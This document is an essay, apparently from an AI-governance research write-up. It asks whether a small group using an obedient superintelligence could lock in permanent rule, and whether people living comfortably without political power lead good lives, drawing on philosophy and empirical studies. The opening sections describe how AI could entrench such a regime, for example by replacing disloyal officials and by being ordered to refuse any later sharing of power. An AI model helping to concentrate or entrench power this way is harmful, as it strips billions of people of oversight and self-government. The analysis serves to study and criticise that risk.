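They could also make their rule permanent without deciding to. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if AI greatly sped up technological and social change, people could face many wars and shifts of power within a year. Human leaders might have to make society much more stable to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they had set up tight enforcement and constant checks on important AI systems, extending the arrangement from decades to centuries might take little more effort.

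### Why AI could make a regime last

Lock-in happens when a previously uncertain feature of the long-term future becomes very unlikely to change. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could make a regime last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, by removing the main causes that have ended past regimes.

| Cause | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies |
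| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI doesn't age, and better medicine might stop humans from ageing |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant regime could stay ahead of its rivals or halt research |
| Rebellion | Soldiers or officials turn against a ruler | Loyal AI could do their jobs |

Foreign countries can also weaken a regime just by being better places to live. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the paper cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Under a worldwide regime, outsiders would have no other country to compare with their own.

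The paper also mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that ending ageing would extend the average dictator's rule by only four years. Most dictators presumably lose power before they die of old age. If so, loyal AI might prolong their rule much more than medicine would.

A regime also has to keep its original aims. This is hard for human institutions because each generation interprets the founders' wishes differently. An AI regime could store many copies of its instructions and use error-correcting codes to repair any damage. It could ask a fresh copy of the original AI how to handle a new problem. If scientists learned to copy human minds into computers, it could even ask a founder. It could put the same question to many copies and follow the majority, or test copies in simulated emergencies to see whether any had become disloyal. It could also forbid anyone to investigate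 new ideas that threatened to change its values.

All this assumes that people have learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, and that the regime has no serious economic or military rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that a regime could preserve information and defeat its opponents on Earth, but less sure that it could prevent every gradual change in its AI's values. An alien civilisation could also disrupt the regime. They argue only that such a regime is possible, and say that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build one they could never change. Holden Karnofsky has also argued that societies could become stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists this claim among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

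A group controlling an obedient superintelligence would already meet the most demanding of these assumptions. But if the AI always obeyed the living controllers, the regime could change whenever they changed their minds, even if the AI's own values stayed fixed for a million years. To exclude outsiders permanently, the controllers would have to order the AI to refuse any later request to share power, including their own.

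## Whether a comfortable life without power is a good life

Controllers who permanently excluded outsiders from power would decide how every later generation lived. They could also take away outsiders' comfort at any time, but suppose they never do.

Marta is forty, healthy and rich. She lives by a lake with a husband and two children who love her, builds wooden boats, and teaches the neighbours' children to sail them. She is free to say, read and worship what she likes, and to travel anywhere. But she has no say in who commands the AI, what it may do, or what happens to the planet's land and energy. Even if everyone she knows agreed with her about one of these things, the controllers could ignore them.

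### What Marta lacks under the main theories of welfare

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. By that measure Marta lacks very little. Powerlessness harms her only if it makes her anxious, humiliated or bored, and we can learn how often it would only from surveys and experiments. If she felt humiliated, the controllers could offer her a drug without side effects that removed the feeling. A consistent hedonist would have to call that a complete solution.

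Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Suppose Marta wants a certain forest left standing. If the controllers happen to like forests, she gets her wish without any influence. But if she wants to help decide what happens to the forest, the controllers can't satisfy her while keeping the decision for themselves. A lack of power might make a keen campaigner miserable, while someone equally comfortable who never thinks about politics would lose nothing by it.

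Many desire theorists don't count wishes that have too little to do with a person's own life. If you hoped that a sick stranger would recover, and he does years later without your knowledge, your life hasn't obviously gone better. A wish to help govern the society you live in seems close enough to your own life to count.

Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. Marta has friends and can learn anything that isn't dangerous. She has a great deal of autonomy in her private life, but no say in the rules she shares with everyone else. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that she thinks everyone needs for a life of dignity, and one of them includes being able to take part effectively in political choices. On Nussbaum's view, Marta lacks something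 she needs for a life of dignity, and no amount of money can make up for it.

Marta's loss in achievement is harder to identify. A superintelligence could design a better boat in a second, but it could do so even if outsiders shared control of it. Her exclusion from power prevents only achievements that require it, such as ending an injustice or changing a law against the controllers' wishes. Few people achieve anything like that today, though many more contribute to such efforts.

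Jane Austen never had a vote, and hardly anyone thinks this made her life bad. We can agree and still believe Parliament wronged her by denying her the vote. Marta's life might likewise be very good, even if the controllers had no right to arrange it for her.

### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we have good reasons not to plug in for life, because we want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If he is right, there is more to a good life than pleasant experience, which hedonists deny.

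Unlike life in Nozick's experience machine, most of Marta's life in the gilded cage is real. Her husband loves her, her boats float, and if one of her pupils falls into the lake, she can save the child from drowning. Nozick's argument gives her no reason to think less of any of this.

The comparison works better if someone deceives her. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a future of hollow elections. In that future, a volunteer who spent a year getting a candidate elected would feel she had changed her country, although she had changed nothing. If the controllers also gave people artificial friends who only pretended to care about them, much more of life would resemble the tank.

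Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result that its user would have produced. A kind superintelligence would come close to this. Marta could mention that the lake was dirty and find it clean the next morning. Nozick suspected that people would still feel something was missing, because they want to live their lives themselves instead of having machines do it for them. That worry fits the gilded cage better than the tank example does. But sharing power would remove only part of it, because even if Marta and her fellow voters chose to clean the lake, the AI would still do all the cleaning.

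People may also refuse to plug in because they are attached to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, many preferred to stay. People born into a comfortable life without power might well prefer to keep it too.

### Whether contentment counts if people had no alternative

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster explains adaptive preferences through the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Adaptive preferences are desires that people unknowingly adjust to fit what they can get. Elster distinguishes this adjustment from deliberately learning to want less. If Marta had thought hard about politics and chosen boats instead, her contentment would be more truly her own than if she had stopped caring because caring was useless.

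The economist Amartya Sen thought that such adjustment made people's reports of their welfare unreliable. He cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Nussbaum describes Indian women who saw nothing wrong with their own malnutrition until they learned that other people lived differently.

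A doctor could have found that these women were unwell, but would find nothing wrong with Marta. She lacks only power, and people disagree about whether power is good for her. Sen's examples are therefore a reason not to treat her contentment as proof that power is worthless, but they are not independent evidence that she is badly off.

Citizens of democracies may have adapted too. Their schools teach them to value elections, and they might care much less about voting if they had grown up without it. People also come to terms with growing old and never being famous, and we don't usually think their peace of mind is false.

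Discounting Marta's satisfaction is also paternalistic. She is an intelligent adult with plenty of time to think, and a philosopher who overrules her opinion of her own life treats her somewhat as the controllers do. This is a good objection to making her poorer for the sake of her autonomy, but it doesn't justify refusing her a choice. The controllers could give her a vote, let her hear from people who valued theirs, and ask her after ten years whether she wanted to keep it. If most outsiders gave their votes back, that would be much better evidence that they could live well without power than the contentment of people who had never had a vote, though their children would still need a choice of their own.

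Controllers who were too frightened to run such a trial for the whole world could start with one town.

### Living under a kind master

Republican philosophers, who have no connection with the American party, think that people are free only if they have no master. Philip Pettit, the best known of them today, describes in an interview with Persuasion a Roman image of a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still considered this slave unfree, because he could do what he liked only as long as his master allowed it.

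Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines domination more exactly. You interfere with someone's choice if you remove one of her options, attach a penalty to it, deceive her about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. You dominate her if you have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if you never use it. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, meeting other people, moving house and managing one's own affairs. Marta seems to have all of these liberties, but on Pettit's account she only has permission to do these things, because the controllers could stop her whenever they chose.

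She would be dominated even if she never found out. Pettit argues that someone who learns years later that another person had such power over her can correctly conclude that she had been less free than she thought.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* compares the slaves of a well-meaning master with those of a cruel one. The first group are better off, but republicans say they are no freer. A slave who learns to read his master's moods may avoid many beatings without becoming any freer. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". Republicans therefore want to reduce the master's power instead of improving his character.

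Republicans should still give the gilded cage some credit. People who can't meet their basic needs may have to submit to an exploitative employer or rely on charity, and some republicans support an unconditional basic income for this reason. Marta has no boss or landlord, and she could leave a violent husband without becoming poor. The gilded cage would free billions of people from domination by employers, landlords and spouses, but it would subject them all to the same group of rulers.

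Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, objects that domination in Pettit's sense is everywhere. Marta's neighbours could band together and rob her, so they seem to dominate her too. Pettit answers that her neighbours might form such a group one day, but no group with that power exists now. This distinction makes the controllers a much clearer case of domination than the neighbours, because the controllers have already organised, know what they can do, and could act immediately.

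Domination also comes in degrees, according to a separate entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pettit distinguishes three powers a state might have: to keep people inside its borders, to single out individuals, and to choose which general laws to impose. Controllers could give up the first by letting people leave for settlements the controllers didn't rule, and the second by making the AI apply the same rules to everyone. Marta would then be safe from a controller with a personal grudge, but not from a bad law that applied to all outsiders.

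Republicans disagree about whether limits of this kind would be enough. Some think power stops being dominating once effective, publicly known rules reliably control it. They would say that an irrevocable order to the AI to keep everyone fed and housed would make outsiders freer, at least with regard to food and housing. Others think the people subject to the power must share control of it. They would see the same order as a very good gift from a master, because outsiders had no part in making it and couldn't change it.

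### Sparrow on friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of computers taking control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's philosophy to argue that even this outcome would be a disaster. Many researchers hope to build a superintelligence that cares about people, but Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", since a dog can roam the house only as long as its owner allows it.

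One objection is that an AI acting only in people's interests wouldn't interfere arbitrarily. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest its use and stop a ruler who won't listen. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but he assumes that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

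Sparrow then imagines an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He argues that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it did want to. To be free, they would need an AI that was unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits. Many people would find it hard to see why they should fear a desire that could never arise.

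His argument is easier to defend when the rulers are human. Nobody designed the controllers' desires or can guarantee that they will never change. If the AI obeys the controllers completely, Marta depends on them as a subject depends on a king. The comparison with pets is also less flattering to human rulers, because a dog couldn't run the household, while outsiders can govern as well as the controllers and did so until recently.

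By Pettit's rough "eyeball test," citizens have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Marta might be on friendly terms with a controller who sailed on her lake, but she would still have good reason to let him win a race. Sparrow expects people to try to please a powerful AI, much as pets try to please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react.

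He nevertheless accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular and that people should recognise what they would be giving up. Someone who defends a comfortable life without power could agree, and argue that a world without poverty or disease would be a spectacular enough benefit.

### Inferior standing without suffering

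The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, rather than to compensate them for bad luck. On this view, giving everyone $500,000 would not solve the main problem if eight billion people still had to defer to a handful of others.

Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) makes a related argument. In an essay for Rorotoko, he explains that people object to being set beneath someone else in a social hierarchy, and that neither a fair distribution of goods nor respect for natural rights fully accounts for this objection. He treats equal standing as valuable in itself. Sharp (2023) notes in a review of the book that Kolodny also denies that the objection is really about domination. In *Replies*, a response to other critics, Kolodny calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam" of different worries.

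People can be inferior in this sense because somebody has power over them, because others have more power over the rest of society, or because others receive more respect for no good reason. Kolodny thinks such inequalities matter less when they are brief, confined to one part of life or easy to escape. A captain, for example, may give orders on a boat and still be everyone's equal on shore. The controllers' superiority would extend to almost every part of life, and Marta could never escape it.

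A sceptic might wonder who has a complaint if nobody feels any worse. But if a country denied the vote to one ethnic group, most people would call this unjust, even if the country paid the group's members generously and they didn't mind. The sceptic can reply that we react this way because every real case we know of involved contempt and cruelty, and that we would feel differently if we could truly imagine a case without them. Kolodny thinks that equal standing explains many familiar beliefs, including beliefs about discrimination, corruption and democracy, so his argument doesn't rest on any single example.

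Kolodny and Pettit would probably disagree about controllers who ruled in secret. As Pettit reads Kolodny, people are inferior only if they register the other side's greater power, for example by feeling afraid or grateful. If elections continued and nobody outside the group knew who really governed, outsiders might be dominated without being inferior. Pettit also infers that a stronger party could end the inferiority by declining to use or welcome its advantage. Modest controllers who stayed hidden could then escape Kolodny's objection and keep all their power. Pettit is a critic of Kolodny, who might reject this reading. If it is accurate, Kolodny's theory misses much of what is wrong with secret rule.

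### Whether ordinary people have any power to lose

Defenders of a comfortable life without power can reply that ordinary people already have almost no influence. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) calculated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. Using polls from a week before the election, they multiplied the chance that the winner would need a particular state by the chance that the vote there would then be tied. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million.

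Someone who voted in 15 such elections would have about one chance in four million of ever deciding one. Losing this chance seems very unlikely to ruin anyone's life.

A very small chance of changing an outcome can still be valuable if the outcome affects enough people. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that in an election with a single count and a real contest, one vote's chance of deciding the result can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. He assumes only that there is one most likely result and that other results become less likely the further they are from it.

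Suppose a million people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. That 10% is spread over about half a million possible results, from winning by a single vote to winning every vote. Each of these is further from the most likely result than a tie is, so a tie is at least as likely as any one of them. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 0.1 ÷ 500,000, or one in five million. If the electorate doubled, this minimum would halve, but the result would affect twice as many people.

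American presidential elections count votes separately in each state, so Ord's minimum doesn't apply to them directly, but the same reasoning about stakes does. Suppose electing the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans. With a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, an average voter could expect to gain less than a hundredth of a cent personally, but the expected gain for the whole country would be $300 billion divided by 60 million, or $5,000. Voting can therefore be a good way to help other people even though it gives the voter hardly any control over her own life.

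The tiny chance also doesn't measure what voters can do together. Sixty million people who each have almost no influence can dismiss a president, and the president knows this when deciding whether to let a factory pollute Marta's lake. Marta benefits even if she never votes. In the gilded cage, all eight billion outsiders could vote against the controllers, and the controllers would not have to change anything.

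Kolodny cares less about how much influence people have than about whether others have more. If everyone has the same small chance of deciding an election, a voter who loses can't point to anyone whose vote counted for more than hers. But if five controllers decide by majority, and each vote is as unpredictable as a coin toss, each controller has a 37.5% chance of casting the deciding vote, while Marta has no chance.

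Pettit suggests a test for people on the losing side of a decision. Suppose the government decides to build a prison near your home. If you share equally in a system that really controls the government, you may have good reason to think you were unlucky rather than that somebody in power wished you ill. If the controllers drained Marta's lake to cool a data centre, they might have done it because they disliked her, or she might just have been unlucky. She would have no independent court or election to give her reason to believe it was only bad luck.

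Existing democracies often fail this test too. Rich people have much more influence than their single vote gives them, and a minority can lose every time under rules that formally treat everyone alike. Some people live under governments they can't vote out. For them, the gilded cage might not take away any power they have now, but it would end any hope of gaining some.

The reply that each voter has only a tiny influence therefore rebuts the claim that a single vote makes a large difference to the voter's own welfare, but it is a much weaker defense of rulers whom nobody can remove.

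### How the gilded cage compares with other futures

A comfortable life without power can be compared with three other futures. In the first, outsiders share power and are just as safe and comfortable. In the second, the controllers keep most people poor and frightened. In the third, humanity dies out.

| View | Sharing power safely or the gilded cage? | Gilded cage or harsh rule? | Harsh rule or extinction? |
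|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Nearly equal | Gilded cage | Harsh rule only if people feel more pleasure than pain |
| Desire theory | Sharing power, for people who want a say | Gilded cage | Harsh rule if people get enough of what they want |
| Objective-list theory | Sharing power | Gilded cage | Harsh rule if enough love, knowledge and other goods survive |
| Republican freedom | Sharing power, by a wide margin | Both unfree, though harsh rule interferes more | Freedom alone can't settle it |
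| Equal standing | Sharing power, by a wide margin | Both unequal, though harsh rule usually adds contempt | Equality alone can't settle it |

A person who cared only about avoiding domination or inferiority would have to prefer human extinction to the gilded cage, since nobody has a master or a superior after humanity dies out. That preference is absurd, and republicans can avoid it by treating freedom as one good among others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends. They can then agree with nearly everyone else that Marta's life is far better than no life at all or a life of hunger under the same rulers.

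The serious disagreement is about how much better sharing power would be, which matters if sharing strong AI adds to the risk of extinction. In the earlier example, an outsider who thought having power would make life 20% better could accept an added risk of up to about 17%. Hedonists would usually expect a much smaller improvement, and people who value freedom highly might expect a larger one.

| How much better life would be with power | Highest added risk of extinction worth accepting | The same, if the gilded cage has a 5% chance of ending in extinction |
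|---|---|---|
| No better | 0% | 5% |
| 2% better | 2% | 7% |
| 20% better | 17% | 21% |
| 50% better | 33% | 37% |

These limits assume that people simply compare average outcomes, which few would do when everyone's lives are at stake. Concern for future generations lowers the limits sharply if the restriction is temporary, since future people would lose everything through extinction but little through waiting. If the restriction is permanent, they would lose their share of power too, so counting them increases the losses on both sides equally and leaves the limits unchanged.

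Outsiders who feared an engineered pandemic might want to restrict strong AI themselves. The *Republicanism* entry repeats a relevant example from Pettit. Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the key back tomorrow.

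A public could hand over access to dangerous AI on similar terms. It could appoint guards, have them refuse everyone, and require a long delay before any change took effect, so that angry voters couldn't release the means to make a plague in a single election. Controllers who imposed the same ban without asking would be more like a neighbour who took Andrea's key because he was sure she drank too much. Even if he were right and she were grateful, she would have no way to get the key back.

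A hedonist would see little difference between Bob and the neighbour if Andrea stayed equally healthy and happy with either. A desire theorist would want to know whether she minded. Many objective-list theorists would prefer Bob because Andrea governs her own life through him, and a republican would insist on Bob except in an emergency.

Kolodny might accept somewhat less than a republican would. He thinks officials don't make others inferior if their power meets enough of several conditions. One is that the power serves reasons that favour nobody in particular, such as preventing a pandemic. Others are that officials live under the same rules as everyone else, that they answer to other citizens for what they do, and that citizens have equal influence over them. But he leaves open whether equal influence is always necessary. Guards who obeyed their own ban and answered to the public might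 therefore satisfy him even if voters hadn't chosen them.

An emergency could justify acting before anyone had time to vote. If an AI model that could design a deadly virus were about to leak, every view in the table could support seizing the computers immediately. But once the danger had passed, the controllers could let outsiders vote on whether to keep the ban, with any repeal taking effect ten years later. Fear of a pandemic would not justify stopping outsiders from voting on taxes, forests or Marta's lake.

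## What studies find about living without control or a vote

Nobody has studied people who were rich, safe and permanently without power, but researchers can partly check how often a lack of power makes people feel worse. Economists have compared Swiss people who can vote on many laws with others who can vote on few, and psychologists have given nursing-home residents more control over their days. A vote and control over daily life are very different, and someone who would hate to have a stranger choose her meals may not care who sets the rules for building dams.

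### Swiss cantons with more and less voting

Switzerland's 26 cantons, which resemble American states, differ in how easily citizens can change laws themselves. In some cantons, citizens can force a vote on a new law or a large public expense with a modest number of signatures. Others require more signatures or allow less time to collect them. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (1999) scored every canton from 1 to 6, with higher scores for rules that make this easier. Geneva scored lowest, at 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft highest, at 5.69.

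The economists combined the scores with a 1992 survey of 6,134 residents, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. The average was 8.2, and 29% chose 10. After allowing for age, income, employment, family and type of community, they found that the share choosing 10 was 2.8 percentage points higher for each extra point on the democracy index. That amounts to a difference of 11 percentage points between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft.

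This could happen in at least two ways. Politicians who fear a referendum may govern more as the public wants, which benefits everyone in the canton. Citizens may also value taking part, whatever the result, which economists call procedural utility. Foreign residents live under the same laws but mostly can't vote, so Frey and Stutzer compared them with citizens. For each additional point on the index, the share of people who were completely satisfied was 3.4 percentage points higher among citizens, but only 1.0 percentage point higher among foreigners. They concluded that about two-thirds of the benefit came from taking part.

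If so, controllers might govern exactly as outsiders wished and still deprive them of most of what makes democracy satisfying. But the comparison is shaky, because the sample included only 743 foreigners, and when Frey and Stutzer tested the difference between the groups directly, it narrowly missed even their loosest threshold for statistical significance. Foreigners also differ from citizens in many ways besides the vote.

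Language is a bigger problem for the main result. German-speaking cantons average 4.7 on the index and French-speaking ones 2.8. If French speakers rate their lives lower for some unrelated reason, cantons with more voting will look happier even if voting has no effect. Frey and Stutzer controlled for each canton's majority language and still found that people were happier in cantons with more voting. But Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and found no robust relationship once they took language into account.

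An earlier version of that work appears in *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society* (Fischer 2005), a dissertation by one of the four authors. Fischer followed 3,301 people through three yearly interviews from 2000 to 2002 and reanalysed the 1992 survey. The table gives the estimated effect of one index point on life satisfaction, with the effect divided by its standard error in brackets. Researchers usually want this ratio to be about 2 or more.

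| Language taken into account | 1992 survey | 2000–2002 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 (2.9) | 0.049 (2.6) |
| Canton's majority language | 0.050 (2.0) | 0.019 (0.7) |
| Language of the local community (1992) or family (2000–2002) | 0.042 (1.6) | −0.009 (0.4) |
| Both | 0.041 (1.8) | 0.008 (0.3) |

In the newer data, the effect disappeared whichever measure of language Fischer used. In the 1992 data, it shrank by nearly half but didn't disappear. The 1992 survey deliberately included extra poor and elderly people, and Frey and Stutzer corrected for this by giving them less weight. When Fischer removed the extra people instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant once she included language.

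French speakers may be less satisfied because their cantons give them less say. If so, allowing for language hides a real effect. Frey and Stutzer read their own results roughly this way. But in the newer data, the language a family spoke predicted its satisfaction better than the language of its canton did. French-speaking and German-speaking families in Zurich have the same voting rights, so something else, perhaps upbringing or habits of answering surveys, probably explains much of the difference.

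Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, suspected that earlier researchers had confused satisfaction with life and satisfaction with democracy. They used a 2006 survey in which 5,565 people rated both their lives and the way Swiss democracy works, from 0 to 10. The two ratings correlated at only 0.09. Direct democracy had no substantial positive effect on life satisfaction in any of the 12 models they tried, which used different combinations of language, religion and cantonal finances.

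Holding more ballots did seem to improve what people thought of democracy. The expected rating of democracy was about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in a canton with 12 ballots a year than in a canton with one, with a roughly 90% probability that the effect was positive. The number of ballots mattered more than how easy the rules were. Stadelmann-Steffen suggested in an interview with Swissinfo that the effect might not go beyond people's views of democracy because politics plays a secondary role in most people's lives.

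Foreigners in the 2006 survey rated their own lives 0.43 points lower than citizens did, but they rated Swiss democracy 0.46 points higher. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter think foreigners may view it more favorably because they don't take part. Other foreigners may be comparing it with the government they left. Either way, people without a vote can think well of a system that excludes them, so controllers shouldn't take approval from outsiders as evidence that those outsiders don't want a say.

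There is better evidence that people mind *losing* influence. *Distaste for Centralization* (Flèche, 2015) found that Swiss reforms that centralised local decisions lowered life satisfaction. Language is a much smaller problem here, because a town speaks the same language before and after a reform. But centralisation may also change local services, so people could be unhappy about those rather than the loss of influence.

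The claim that more direct democracy makes people more satisfied with their lives has therefore not held up well. It looks more plausible that direct democracy modestly affects how people judge democracy, and that they feel some distress when decisions move further away from them. These studies can't show what would happen if people lost the vote altogether, because they compare places that all have a lot of democracy. Even in Geneva, citizens elect their government and take part in national referendums. Fischer points out that the most important popular rights in Switzerland are national and identical for every citizen, so a comparison of cantons can't detect their effect.

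The 1992 survey also suggests that losing their jobs could make outsiders less satisfied. Unemployed people were 21 percentage points less likely than employed people to be completely satisfied, even after Frey and Stutzer allowed for income. That is nearly twice the gap between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft. A generous income won't help outsiders much if the unemployed mainly miss being useful. But if they mainly feel ashamed of being idle while their neighbours work, the feeling might fade once nobody has a job.

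### What people give up to keep a decision

People who make their own decisions often get better results, so it is hard to tell whether they also value deciding for its own sake. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tried to separate these motives with an experiment in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). One participant owned a decision that affected both her own earnings and a partner's. She could keep the decision or give it to her partner, and she stated in advance the least the partner would have to do to get it.

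At exactly that point, she should find keeping the decision and giving it up equally attractive, counting everything she cares about. Each option is a gamble with known prizes and chances. Later the owners price both gambles again, this time with nobody making a decision. If an owner cared only about money, the two prices would be the same.

Most participants were willing to accept a less valuable gamble to keep the decision rather than hand it to their partner. On average, owners valued the gamble they turned down about 17% more than the one they kept. For example, if keeping the decision gave an owner a gamble worth $100 to her, she would let her partner decide only if that made the gamble worth about $117.

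The method is clever because it measures how much people value freedom by their choices with real money, not by what they say. But it assumes that people value a gamble consistently in two quite different settings. The sums were also small, and the participants were students, who might feel differently about giving up control to a superintelligence that is far better than they are at nearly everything. For example, someone might pay 17% to keep control of a decision about a few francs, yet gladly let an AI choose her cancer treatment.

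Each owner also had sole control of the decision, whereas a voter shares it with millions. In a later experiment, teams that agreed easily placed much less value on keeping a decision than individuals did, often no detectable value, while teams that argued valued it very highly. So we can't multiply the 17% by the number of decisions a government makes. People might want a vote mainly when they expect to disagree with whoever would otherwise decide. If so, a controlling group that stayed close to public opinion might face little demand for a vote.

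An owner who refuses to hand over a decision may enjoy being in charge, or she may dislike having someone else in charge of her. The 17% figure doesn't separate these motives, and the difference matters for Pettit and Kolodny. If she mostly dislikes having someone else in charge, even a tiny share of a vote could be worth a lot to her, because nobody would then be her master.

### The nursing-home experiment

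Marta decides for herself when to get up, what to build and whom to see. The best-known experiment on this kind of control took place in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) investigated whether residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing to decide.

The researchers picked two floors with similar residents and drew lots to decide which treatment each floor would get. The home's administrator then held a meeting on each floor. She told people on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves and could arrange their rooms as they liked, choose which night to watch a film, and look after a plant. She told people on the second floor that the staff were responsible for them. They also got a film and a plant, but the staff chose the night and watered the plant.

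After three weeks, 93% of the fourth-floor residents the researchers assessed had improved overall, compared with 21% on the second floor. That difference is so large for a short speech and a houseplant that we should be a little suspicious of it. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%, with ratings by staff. People who look after residents every day could easily notice one floor becoming livelier, or expect it to.

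The design has two other weaknesses. The experiment assigned whole floors by lot, so in one sense it compared two cases rather than dozens. A popular new nurse on one floor, or a bad cold on the other, could have produced much of the difference. There was also no third floor without a speech, so the difference could mean that responsibility helped people on the fourth floor or that hearing the staff would take care of everything hurt those on the second. The second possibility may matter more for a gilded cage, because controllers would tell outsiders roughly the same thing.

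Rodin and Langer went back 18 months later. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents higher, and fewer of those residents had died, 7 of 47 (15%) compared with 13 of 44 (30%) on the second floor. They first reported the difference in deaths as clearly significant. In 1978 they published a correction because they had got the test statistic wrong. With the right figure, the difference did not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

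If the treatment had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. If two more people on the fourth floor had died, the gap would have been smaller, and one at least that large would occur by chance about 25% of the time. Both percentages are too low, because the calculation assumes that residents' deaths were independent, when everyone on a floor shared the same staff and the same germs.

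The correction is much less well known than the result. *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, an article in McKnight's, reports that Langer told an audience of care providers decades later that residents tended to live longer if they were responsible for a plant. It also describes a scathing re-examination by the psychologist James Coyne, who complained that the media and textbooks still cite the study widely. It is reasonable to believe that small choices made these residents more active and cheerful for a while, but the claim that choices kept them alive needs much better evidence.

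### Gaining control and then losing it

If a small group took control, most people living in democracies at the time would remember having power, but their grandchildren would not. It would help to know whether losing control is worse than never having had it.

In the 1970s, Richard Schulz randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups. Students visited three of the groups for about two months, and the fourth had no visits. One group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Another couldn't decide but knew the schedule in advance, and a third never knew when a visitor would come. People who could control or predict the visits ended up healthier and more enthusiastic about life than the rest.

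After the visits stopped, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents for up to three and a half years. They reported in 1978 that the people who had benefited most had declined sharply, while the others had stayed about the same. They treated this partly as an ethical problem, because kind researchers had given lonely people something valuable and then taken it away.

Each group had only about ten people, so a couple of serious illnesses could change the result. The study also doesn't show that losing control caused the decline. People who could predict the visits but not control them declined too, and both groups had lost regular company. A more cautious reading is that people do badly when they lose something reliable and pleasant.

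The improvement among the fourth-floor residents in Hamden seemed to last. This may be because they still lived in the same building after the experiment, with the same rooms to arrange and perhaps the same plants to water. Schulz's residents, by contrast, had control over visits only while the visitors kept coming.

Together with Flèche's result on centralisation, this gives some reason to expect the first generation of outsiders to be less content than later ones. Controllers might be tempted to wait for the memory to fade, but any later rise in satisfaction might only be the kind of adaptation that Sen and Elster warned about.

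### Satisfaction in rich countries without much democracy

The Gulf monarchies are the closest examples of whole societies where people live comfortably without political power. The annual World Happiness Report ranks countries using a question from the polling company Gallup, which asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them on step 10 and the worst on step 0, and to say which step they are on. In the 2025 edition, which averaged three years of answers, the United Arab Emirates scored about 6.8, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia about 6.6, and Britain and the United States 6.7. Finland came first with 7.7.

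People in three countries where voters can't remove the ruler rate their lives about as highly as Americans do. These scores don't reflect well-treated citizens alone, because roughly nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners. Gallup's samples in the Gulf have generally covered citizens, Arab expatriates and other people able to answer in Arabic or English, which leaves out many labourers from South Asia. Those labourers often have the least control over their daily lives, since an employer may decide where they live and whether they can change jobs. Leaving them out probably makes the scores too high.

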